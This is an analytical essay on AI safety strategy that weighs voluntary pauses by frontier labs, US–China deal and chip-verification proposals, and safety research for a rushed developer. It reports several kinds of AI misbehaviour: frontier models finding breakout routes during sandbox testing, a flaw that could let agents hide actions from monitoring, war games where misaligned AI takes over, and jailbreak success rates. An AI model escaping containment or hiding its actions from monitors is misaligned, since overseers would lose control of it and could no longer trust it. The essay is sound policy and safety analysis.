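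This is useful safety work, but it overlaps only partly with the work a pause is meant for under Plan C. Plan C's researchers would be trying to make AI systems trustworthy enough to run AI development, which takes more than fixing the environment those systems run in, and they would rely heavily on AI labour. OpenAI's September pause covered internal use of its frontier models as well as their training, so for 11 days those models could do little of the safety research that makes a late pause worthwhile. The main exception seems to have been testing the new defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI had its strongest models try to break out, and they found several routes that the company then closed.

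When a company suspends all use of a frontier model, safety research that depends on that model stops too. OpenAI seems to have recognized this problem in August, when it moved safety and alignment work to its new secure environments before other work. A company following Plan C would want similar environments ready before it paused.

Outsiders have also found weaknesses in OpenAI's defences. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not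 verified the fixes.

Anthropic's delay seems to move more people to safety work. Dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities have joined teams for alignment, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and the company is transferring more than 100 others. If 150 people spent six weeks on safety, they would do about 17 person-years of work, minus the time they need to learn their new jobs. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computing clusters, which would also help protect a lead during a pause.

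### What leaders and staff say about slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI progress. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they did not ask any company to pause. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like AI companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, and told reporters during the August pause that companies and countries needed tools for coordinating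 their pace.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared that summer to a motor race under a caution flag, when every driver has to slow down and nobody may overtake. He noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. A company that slowed down had to hope the others would too.

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk also supported Amodei. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) counted all four of the biggest AI companies as having endorsed a slower pace, even if it reduced growth, within nine hours. But outside evaluators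 don't slow a company down unless it acts on what they find, and nobody had yet agreed how much slower to go.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed three days later. He implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If he is right, each company can decide for itself when a model needs more time. This approach works reasonably well for dangers that a company can see in its own model and fix in a few weeks. It doesn't solve the problem the letter describes, because competitors may overtake a company that needs a long delay.

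Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also rejected the call to slow down. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese edition of the article on Anthropic's delay, points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia's chips.

Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in the second part of his essay, which is mostly about what the law should require of every developer. Two of his proposals resemble a compulsory version of Plan C's pause:

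- For roughly the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to help improve later ones. Regulators could make this much longer, and there would be limited exceptions for safety and alignment work.
- For the first 14 days after training a model, a developer could not use it for research meant to increase capabilities. It could use it for safety, alignment and security.

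For 60 to 90 days, the newest AI labour would go to safety work before capabilities work. A company that did this alone would take a large risk, since the median model has spent only seven weeks at the top of Epoch AI's index, so it makes sense that Amodei wants a law.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied within hours. They want a cap on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be, which would rise as safety methods improve. Before moving up a level, a company would have to show that it could handle the risks of that level, starting with whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. They suggest tracking capability with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki admitted that laboratories calculate it differently, so their results are hard to compare. Altman and Brockman didn't explain what governments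 should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, but they wrote that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than give up human control to build it.

Even willing companies may not be free to slow down together, because competition authorities could treat an agreement between rivals as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

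### How much the pauses show

The pauses cost OpenAI money and delayed its research, though it is hard to say how much. The company writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, a tiny fraction of the $6.7 billion in second-quarter revenue that Liu reports for OpenAI. The lost training time probably cost more, but OpenAI hasn't given a figure. Liu also reports that investors were disappointed that OpenAI was growing more slowly than Anthropic, so the company had a commercial reason not to pause.

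Sceptics have other explanations. Liu describes online commenters who wondered whether the August pause was marketing, or whether "paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders would struggle to tell such an excuse from a real safety pause. These explanations are less convincing for the August pause, which followed a real attack on another company, than for a delay without an incident. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks slowing down suits the companies anyway, because each stronger model costs so much more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its delay, although that day a broker also rated the company favourably and it was added to a major stock index.

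A pause that suits a company's finances still provides time for safety work. But the same company might not pause once automated research makes racing more profitable than it was in 2026, which is a problem for Plan C.

The record supports a modest version of Plan C's assumption. At least two leading developers are willing to put off some capability work for several weeks, and one has done so without an incident forcing it. That makes Plan D, in which the leading company isn't concerned, look somewhat less likely than it did in July, when *AI 2040* came out and put the odds at 25–50%. But no company has stopped all its capability work for months, or held back while a careless rival was visibly catching up.

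How much the managers' willingness to pause matters depends on the lead. If the leader is only seven weeks ahead, Plan C can use little more than a pause of a few weeks, so the short lead limits the plan more than the managers' willingness does. With a lead of six months or a year, their willingness would matter much more, and the pauses of 2026 are little evidence of it. Anthropic's decision in January will be a better test. If Anthropic extends the delay while OpenAI and Meta train their next models, it will have come much closer to burning a lead than any developer has so far.

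## Whether governments do what the plans need

The pauses of 2026 were the companies' own decisions, and they were short. Plans A and B look to governments for more time.

### What Plan A asks for

In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives Plan A four principles: buy time, make AI research completely open, let other companies and countries catch up, and make the progress reversible. To follow them, the US and China would have to do five things:

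- **Agree to slow down.** They forbid AI systems from rapidly improving themselves, and raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same pace.
- **Register the chips.** Each side learns where the other's AI chips are and who owns them.
- **Audit the data centres.** Each side checks that the other isn't using its chips for forbidden training.
- **Open up the research.** Developers publish how they train their models, but not the weights or their customers' conversations.
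- **Make progress reversible.** Each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal.

Neither country would have to trust the other. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the checks in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. New chips are fairly easy to control because only a few factories can make them, so inspectors can check that each one goes to a licensed customer. Most existing chips sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips then move to licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors install monitoring equipment.

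That leaves 1.5% for a secret project. The team calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. This is one reason the slowdown lasts about ten years. Another is that arms-control deals tend to collapse. For example, the US left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after barely two years.

Marsh proposes remedies for two suspicions that could make a deal fail. One side may suspect the other of hiding chips, so he wants the US to start a chip register now. It may also suspect the other of using declared chips for forbidden training. For this, he proposes a kit that restricts a data centre to inference, which means running finished models for customers. The US would need a few thousand vetted people to install and audit the kits, but companies would keep most of their income, so they would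 have less reason to fight the deal.

Kokotajlo says governments could start without any of this equipment by sending people to check that the chips are cold and switched off. That would be expensive, because the chips would earn nothing while they were off. He estimates that a crash programme would take 6 to 18 months to get monitored data centres working. The first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would then add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

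The plan is much vaguer about how the two countries would decide what to allow. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says the plan gives plenty of detail about monitoring and destroying computing power but almost none about decision procedures. Kokotajlo more or less accepts this description. In his account, each country would regulate its own companies, see what the others were doing, and then argue, bargain and threaten. He hopes a more formal process will develop later. But the capability ceiling has to rise every year or so, and the deal could break down each time.

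### What Plan B asks for, and why its authors like it less

Plan B requires a US government that takes the danger seriously, has a lead of at least a year and is ready to obstruct anyone who won't cooperate. The measured lead over China is closer to seven months. Marsh mentions that a law letting the federal government pool computing power and better means of sabotaging foreign data centres could each improve the US position in a race. He is wary of both because they could escalate the conflict.

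China could also sabotage American projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. Plan B looks very much like such a bid. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about how states would react, the US might lose much of the lead it was counting on.

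The authors rank Plan A far above Plan B mainly because a race has no good ending, for the reasons Marsh gave. Marsh also thinks sabotage would gain much less time than a deal. Plan B also concentrates power, because leaders can cite national security to keep the best models, and information about them, to themselves. Under Plan A, several countries have comparable systems and everyone can read how developers trained them.

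Plan B could still help bring about Plan A if China agreed to a deal because it feared losing the race. Marsh is unsure about this, and a bargaining example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a deal is worth 100 in total, to be split between the two countries, while racing is worth 40 to the US and 20 to China. Both countries gain from any split that gives the US more than 40 and China more than 20, which leaves 40 to bargain over.

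Suppose a deal between the US and China is worth 100 in total, and racing is worth 40 to the US and 20 to China. That leaves 40 to bargain over. If the US becomes better at racing at China's expense, racing might be worth 60 to the US and nothing to China. There is still 40 to bargain over, but China has to accept a worse deal. If racing becomes more attractive to the US without hurting China, the values are 60 and 20, which leaves only 20 to bargain over. Policies that make a race look safer can therefore make a deal less likely, even when they are good policies for a country that will race anyway.

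### What governments have agreed to so far

In the weeks before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, few people expected it to achieve much on AI. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that the United States and China had held no official AI talks since 2024. American officials wanted a joint working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate, but AI became one item in a meeting about trade. On 8 September, the FBI and the National Security Agency had accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

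Some signs were more encouraging. *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that China's spy chief had published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. A US official thought the warning reflected private thinking in Xi's government. Top US officials still doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement.

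The summit did a little better than the forecasts. Axios reported that the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. A week earlier, The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) had recommended something close to this. It argued against a package deal and recommended that each side see enough of the other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless speed. Marsh's suggested first agreement would go further by letting each country check the other's large data centres.

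Four days after the announcement, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence that no court can enforce. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. These powers mostly concern models that developers sell or release in Europe. A company could continue training its next model and using it for research while the Commission kept its previous model off the EU market.

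California, New York and Illinois have their own laws on frontier AI. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Those internal models matter most once AI does much of the research. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. No US state can make a treaty with China, so state laws can't provide the kind of slowdown that Plan A needs.

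| Measure | Does it give a developer time? | Does it give outsiders information? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Some, to the outside auditors |
| US–China dialogue | No, unless it leads to limits | Some, between the two governments |
| EU AI Act | Hardly; it can delay a release in Europe but not training | Yes, mostly to the Commission |
| California's law | No | Yes, to the state and the public |
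| New York's law | No | Yes, from January 2027 |

These measures provide information but almost no extra time. A government gives a careful developer more time only if it also slows that developer's rivals. An order against a single company's model shrinks that company's lead, because its rivals carry on.

Governments can act faster than this list suggests. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from opposing all AI regulation to using export controls to stop the deployment of an Anthropic model, because officials feared that users could get around its safeguards. Politicians who oppose a slowdown one year might order one the next. But Plan A requires two rivals to cooperate for years, which is harder than ordering one company to stop a deployment.

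### Would either country agree?

The most common objection to Plan A is that it will never happen, and thezvi collects several versions of it. One critic, Yishan, thinks that China might accept equality with America in AI but would not sign a deal that made American superiority permanent. Another, Prakash, adds that America will insist on staying ahead. If both are right, no terms would satisfy both countries.

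Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China won't accept permanent second place. He concludes that the US must be prepared to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. In the bargaining example, this threat lowers what China expects from a race. The threat works only if the US would give up the throttling in return for a deal.

Kokotajlo argues that a deal could leave each country with something it values. The US would give up its lead in methods, since the research would be public, but it would keep its lead in computing power. China has roughly a seventh of America's computing power, so it would gain a lot from seeing the methods. He thinks Chinese leaders probably don't want a deal at present, because they expect their position to improve with time and don't take loss of control very seriously. They may change their minds if they conclude that they can't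 catch up. The US is perhaps less likely than China to want a deal, because the country in the lead is always tempted to keep going.

This is a reasonable account of why a deal might suit both countries, but it depends on both governments changing their minds at about the same time. China becomes more interested in a deal as it falls behind, but that is when America has the least reason to stop.

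A crisis could change both at once. In the AI Futures Project's roughly 100 war games, the players often agreed to shut down AI after a disaster, though usually too late. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, tells Liron Shapira that he expects an AI incident with a large death toll to make Trump deal directly with Xi. He considers a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. The US would then have to be sure that China had really stopped, and Harris says the technology to check this confidently doesn't exist yet.

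Harris and Kokotajlo seem to disagree about whether verification is ready, but they may mean different kinds of verification. Inspectors can already confirm that a known data centre is off, but not yet that there are no others, or that one that is running is serving customers rather than training a new model. A deal made in a panic would probably begin with chips that everyone could see were off, and it would come under pressure every day they stayed off.

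### Is superintelligence close enough to justify it?

Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers AI, found the scenario so implausible that he struggled to know where to start. He describes a gulf between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. thezvi disagrees with Lee about the technology but accepts that someone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and anything like it.

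That seems right for the plan as a whole, which restricts what companies may build and has two governments monitor most of the world's AI chips. Ramez Naam, another critic, calls its proposals well-intentioned but profoundly authoritarian. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects this charge. The plan does leave laptops and small servers alone, because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres. The governments' role is less reassuring, because they would gain a lot of control over a very valuable industry.

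The objection is much weaker against the preparations. A chip register and a working inference-only kit would cost little compared with spending on data centres, and governments could leave the kit unused if AI progress stalled.

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, is unsure who is right about superintelligence and suggests a compromise. The two camps would agree in advance on some triggers, such as a very severe pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occurred. Both camps could accept this because each expects to be proved right about whether the triggers will occur. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, since people have already ignored many supposed red lines. Buterin's examples would also come very late, since AI might well have been doing its own research for some time before unemployment passed 25%.

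### Hope, forecast and the order of events

Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the scenario, objected that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Kokotajlo concedes the team could have been clearer. His rule is that everything in the scenario is a prediction except its main recommendations, but a few details are part prediction and part recommendation. For example, the scenario's citizens' dividend goes to every American and later to everyone in the world, but foreigners get less. The team recommends a dividend with some foreign aid, but would want more aid than it predicts.

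The mixture matters most where the scenario covers the deal itself. The scenario assumes that America makes good choices and then describes how everyone else would react, so it can show what might follow if America chose Plan A, but it provides little evidence that America will choose it.

Ngo also argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than a race with China, and this changed Kokotajlo's mind. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. China would have more reason to believe an offer from a country that had already made real sacrifices, and many American voters want regulation whatever China does.

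One rule he suggests would require frontier companies to use at least 80% of their computing power to serve customers. They may now use about half for research and training, and that share would fall to 20%. He guesses that the rule would slow AI progress by 25% to 50%, and that an agency could enforce it without much expertise.

The rule would use up some of the US lead over China. If the US is seven months of progress ahead and slows to half its old pace, while China advances at the old US pace, China gains half a month of progress every month and catches up in 14 months. With a 25% slowdown, it takes 28 months. Kokotajlo thinks that China would slow down too, because so much of its progress comes from copying American work, in which case the lead would last longer. By these rough figures, the US could probably slow down for a year or more before it needed a deal. Unlike a voluntary pause,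 the rule would also bind a careful company's American rivals.

### What happens if the deal collapses?

Tom Davidson of Forethought raises the most detailed objection. Plan A holds back improvements in software while the world keeps building chips. If the deal fails, the race restarts with far more computing power than before, a stockpile he compares to dry tinder.

His argument uses the AI Futures Project's own estimates. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If computing power has grown by a factor of C, the speed-up is

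5^(log₁₀ C).

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would run 25 (5²) times as fast in 2033, taking two weeks, and about 600 (5⁴) times as fast in 2040, taking less than a day. A country that feared a secret project elsewhere would be tempted to go first.

The plan's answer is mutually assured compute destruction. American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. The United States would build new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build new ones in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's without attacking its homeland. If both sides did this, the chips built since the deal would be gone, and any new race would start from roughly the level of computing power at the time of the deal. Even partial success would help, because losing 90% of the world's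 computing power in 2033 would make an intelligence explosion take about ten weeks instead of two.

Davidson doubts that countries could detect cheating and respond within days, and doubts even more that they would choose to respond. Under nuclear deterrence, neither side fires because the other would fire back. The same logic would stop China from destroying American data centres, since it would lose its own in return. China would also fall further behind. In the scenario's 2040, it has about half as much computing power as the US, but it would have only a tenth as much if both countries had to fall back on older chips in storage. The attacks would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the winner could quickly rebuild, and by then those might make up most of the economy.

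Kokotajlo replies that a failed deal would leave the world no worse off than no deal, and probably better off, because people would have learned more about alignment in the meantime. That is plausible if the destruction happens. If it doesn't, the race might be over in days, and the extra knowledge would have to make up for that, so his reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

Davidson would first freeze the construction of chips and factories and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. He admits that software is easier for a secret project to steal, and that smaller models that rely on cleverer methods may reason in ways that people can't read. He still prefers to start with a freeze because governments could allow more chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips they already had. Overall he is sympathetic to Plan A. A larger stock of chips would make an uncontrolled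 race faster, but this adds little harm if such a race is almost certain to end in catastrophe anyway.

### Would a shutdown be better?

Soares values Plan A mainly as a possible route to Plan S. Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that countries could keep stable deals for decades.

He prefers Plan A partly because there might be a secret project. If the open projects keep advancing, governments can adjust those projects' speed to stay ahead of it, whereas during a shutdown even a slow secret project would eventually overtake everyone. Soares worries about what people would do with the extra progress. He expects them to push on when the evidence favors backing off, and more capable AI helpers wouldn't change that.

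Plan S could also end in a very fast race if its shutdown collapsed after 20 years, because in the scenario's version chip factories may keep expanding, though slowly and under tight regulation. Freezing chip production would reduce this risk under either plan.

### How likely Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is

In late July 2026, the authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. That is slightly above the 3–15% in Hamamoto's account, perhaps because their estimate includes similar deals. Kokotajlo thinks complete openness about research is probably the least likely part of the plan. He cites a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan goes ahead.

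By the time he spoke to the legal site Lawfare on 3 August, he had revised his estimate of the plan's chances, presumably upward. He called the July letter from more than 1,000 AI company employees and the favourable response from OpenAI and Anthropic "really encouraging". He gave both interviews before the September summit and the White House accord.

He thinks there is an even chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, but in the scenario the deal comes in 2029. If his median is right, governments that followed the scenario's timetable would be too late, which gives him another reason to want domestic rules first.

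### Research for governments that don't cooperate

If Plan A has at most a one-in-five chance, governments will probably do something other than what it needs. They may be absent, slow, captured by the companies they regulate, or in favour of going faster. Researchers can prepare for each of these cases.

An absent government doesn't know enough to act. Marsh wants Congress to set up a small joint committee for two years, with its own expert staff and the power to demand documents from AI companies. Until something like that exists, researchers can produce evidence that officials without technical training can use. A useful report on a dangerous behaviour would explain what the system did, how often, whether other groups got the same result, and what a government could require in response. Most research papers leave out the last part. Real incidents are especially valuable because nobody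 can dismiss them as artificial tests, so it is worth deciding in advance what investigators should record.

A plan may also depend on a foreign government that refuses inspections. Marsh thinks US intelligence agencies could find a high proportion of the world's AI chips without permission, because data centres are large and give off a lot of heat. Finding the chips would not show what they are being used for. Researchers could test whether outsiders can tell training from inference by the pattern of a site's power use, and how easily an operator could disguise that pattern.

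Chips that report their own location would also help. Bills introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025 would require this of export-controlled chips, according to Fudan University. Smuggling is a problem even if the US and China both want a deal, because China can't prove what it did with chips that its own officials can't find.

If governments are slow to act, the plans need work that shortens the time between a decision to slow down and a verified slowdown. That time is currently 6 to 18 months with a crash programme, unless governments are willing to switch the chips off. The leading company might be two months ahead of its American rivals and seven months ahead of China, so even a six-month programme would outlast its lead over the American rivals and use up most of its lead over China. The most valuable projects are therefore those that inherently take a long time: testing inference-only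 kits in small data centres, training installers, and drafting a narrow agreement that two leaders could sign in a week.

Captured regulators look at the evidence but reach the conclusion that suits the industry. This might happen because of lobbying, or because everything they know comes from the companies. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on its chips. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, most probably in the plan's early years. Capture would make that mistake more likely.

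Research can make regulators easier to check. Researchers could give reviewers safety cases with deliberate flaws and count how many of the flaws they catch. They could also design tests that outside groups can repeat without the developer's help. If a company won't open its research to outsiders, Kokotajlo suggests having a rival's AI system examine everything in a data centre, report only whether anyone has broken the rules, and then be deleted. Nobody has built such an auditor yet. Even ordinary disclosure is incomplete; according to The Korea Times, only five of China's ten leading developers reported any safety test results with a release over the past year.

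A government that is pushing for speed won't accept a slowdown, but it may fund research that also helps it race. Protecting models from theft is the clearest example, and a racing government also has reasons to want AI systems that follow its orders. Evidence about loss of control may persuade such a government if it shows a threat to the government's own power. China's spy chief wrote about the threat to the Communist Party, and American officials might respond to a demonstration that a military system could ignore its commanders.

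Governments can also decide to speed up AI development again after a slowdown has begun. In a few of the war games that started from a Plan A agreement, the countries limited computing power without opening up the research. Few people could study the AI systems, and alignment had barely advanced after several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls this happening about twice in some ten games. The players were mostly acting out their own expectations, so the games are weak evidence about how often it would happen. Researchers can still prepare for it by deciding in advance which experiments they would run in a slowdown, how they would get access to the models, and which results they would want to have if the slowdown ended after a year.

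## Safety research for rushed developers with few resources

In Plan D, governments do little and the leading company isn't worried about misalignment, so safety work falls to the few employees who are. Shlegeris discusses what those employees could do in *Ten people on the inside*.

### Ten concerned employees

The company in this scenario occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, least of all the possibility that its systems are scheming. Ten of its employees do take it seriously, and the company, like many start-ups, mostly lets people build what they want. But these ten have little political capital, and they can continue only as long as letting them work is less trouble than firing them.

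Their options are much the same as a responsible developer's. They can collect concrete evidence of the danger, so that the company takes it more seriously. They can add safeguards to make an AI system less likely to escape or do other serious damage. They can also do alignment research to develop a model that people could trust, as far as possible, with important decisions.

Whatever the ten add has to use little computing power, because they control little of it. It also needs low compliance overhead, meaning little extra work for staff who didn't ask for it, because the company will remove a safeguard that makes other people's work harder. The ten can make their own tools as complicated as they like, as long as nobody outside the team has to deal with the complexity.

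Small burdens add up quickly. If the company has 1,000 researchers and a safeguard takes each of them five minutes a day, the total is 83 hours a day, about as much as the whole ten-person team works. The team might consider this a minor inconvenience, but their managers would see it as doubling what the company spends on the team.

Shlegeris thinks that ten thoughtful people inside a rushed developer could still reduce the risk substantially. Commenters were less sure, because teams in the company might not share information unless the ten asked for it. The company might also decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them. Once AI did most of the work, the leaders might run a secret project with a small trusted group that excluded the ten.

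The ten might also leave. One commenter had talked to many people who left jobs at leading AI companies because they thought their employer wasn't cautious enough. Most had found working there unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. The commenter usually advises people to stay if the company has very few safety staff.

### How much computing power they would get

Shlegeris imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. At the same share per person as other researchers, ten people out of 1,000 would get 1%. A commenter who had argued for the higher figure, presumably Greenblatt, thought the ten could justify some of their requests on other grounds. For example, a company might already want to monitor how its staff use its models, or to have a model that gives good forecasts and advice.

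A critic, apparently Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind (another commenter calls him Rohin), thought even 1% was too high. He argued that such safety teams need less computing power than teams that train large models, and that the company would value their work less than other researchers' work. He estimated 0.3%, or perhaps 1% if the ten were unusually well chosen. In a company with 100,000 AI chips, the three estimates of 3%, 1% and 0.3% come to 3,000, 1,000 and 300 chips.

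Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. Because the promise didn't include computing power OpenAI secured later, it could amount to less than 3% of the company's total over that period.

If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in its compute spending, 1 unit in the first year would become 3, 9 and 27 in the next three, for a total of 40. If the promise meant 20% of the 2023 level in each of the four years, the team would get 0.8 units, or 2% of the total. If it meant 5% of that level each year, the team would get 0.2 units, or 0.5%. So the commenter was probably right, although the promise would have been generous in the first year.

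Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about half a dozen unnamed people who knew the work of the OpenAI safety team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. They said the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. The team had about 25 people, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. According to Kahn's sources, only Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had enough influence to argue for the team's share. He stopped playing any role in its work after he voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 and Altman returned. Most of the sources said the problems got worse after that, though one said they had existed from the start.

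If a team with a public promise and a co-founder in charge struggled to get chips, ten employees with neither should probably plan for the lowest of the three estimates. The critic didn't think this mattered much, because people can do useful safety work with 0.3% of a company's computing power.

### Whether anything useful leaves colleagues alone

His main objection was about compliance overhead. He thought there were "approximately zero useful things" that don't make somebody's work harder. AI companies' systems are complicated, and the people who run them work under many constraints. Even finding out how a system works means interrupting someone. Another commenter agreed and added that engineers stop working on something once it barely works, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

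One reply was that the critic was generalising from Google, which has more complicated systems than most companies. The ten would also mostly work on models that the company uses internally, which would involve fewer legal requirements than a public product. The critic conceded, as a partial exception, that the ten could check records of internal use afterwards without making anyone wait. That would still make some people's work harder, but probably not by much, and the company might welcome it if it learned something useful from the same analysis. Redwood's research on overseeing AI agents that may be misaligned suits this scenario best when one team can handle most of the complexity.

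The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If Shlegeris's condition means that colleagues must not notice any extra work, the critic is probably right that almost nothing meets it. But companies often accept extra work when they benefit from it. One commenter suggested safeguards that also improve the product, for example by catching jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

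A company's willingness to take on extra work can also change suddenly. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI accepted a large computing bill for monitoring its models. If ten employees had proposed this a month earlier, the company might have refused. It therefore makes sense for such employees to prepare some safeguards that are too burdensome for now, so they can offer them after an incident.

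### Five tests for low-resource research

Shlegeris's scenario suggests five tests for whether a line of research suits a rushed developer:

- **Low running cost.** It has to fit into a budget of between 0.3% and 3% of the company's computing power, with something left over for research.
- **Little compliance overhead.** Colleagues can mostly ignore it.
- **Finished before people need it.** Ten people who are busy keeping up with new models won't have time to invent a method and get it working.
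- **Usable without its inventors.** Most people who care about the problem will work outside the company, and the insiders who know a tool best may leave.
- **Useful if half done.** The company may bring a release forward, or stop the project.

The table applies these to five lines of work. The entries are judgements.

| Line of work | Low running cost | Little compliance overhead | Finished in advance | Usable without its inventors | Useful if half done |
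|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes that read a model's internal activity | yes | mostly | partly | with good instructions | yes |
| Ready-made alignment audits | yes | until they find something | mostly | yes | yes |
| Demonstrations of misaligned behaviour | yes | yes | partly | yes | less so |
| Filters that remove risky documents from training data | yes | some work for the data team | yes | yes | yes |
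| AI with mathematical guarantees of safety | no | no | no | no | hardly |

A probe reads the internal activity of one model, so somebody has to retrain it for each new model. Outsiders can write the code and collect the examples in advance, so insiders have fairly little left to do.

An alignment audit checks a model for signs of misalignment. The audit itself requires no work from anyone outside the team, but if the team finds a serious fault, they will want the company to retrain the model, and complying would take the company a great deal of work. A partial audit is still useful because each check can find a fault by itself.

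Demonstrations take few resources, but a half-finished one may do harm by giving sceptics something easy to dismiss. One commenter pointed out that a careless company may also stop its staff from collecting or publishing evidence against its own models. It may distrust evidence from outsiders too. Both problems might be avoided if outsiders publish the experiment and insiders run it on the company's newest model.

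Data filters have to be ready before pretraining starts, and they won't help with a model that already exists. But the data team can apply a finished filter along with the others it uses.

The last row covers the research programme of David Dalrymple (davidad), which aims for AI systems with mathematical guarantees that they will stay within safe limits. This could provide much stronger assurance than any of the other four, and many researchers take it seriously. But one commenter had less hope for it than for Redwood's weaker, less demanding techniques because of its high safety tax, meaning the extra money and time needed to build a system safely and the performance lost by doing so. A rushed company won't rebuild its systems around a method that its rivals don't need. The programme would suit Plan A's ten-year slowdown much better.

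### What safeguards cost to run

The best cost figures are for safeguards against misuse. Companies have commercial reasons to make these safeguards cheap because they run them on millions of conversations. All the figures here come from the developers themselves.

In 2025, Anthropic introduced a safeguard that uses classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block exchanges that look dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The safeguard also increased computing costs by 23.7%, which a company that didn't take the risk seriously would be unlikely to pay.

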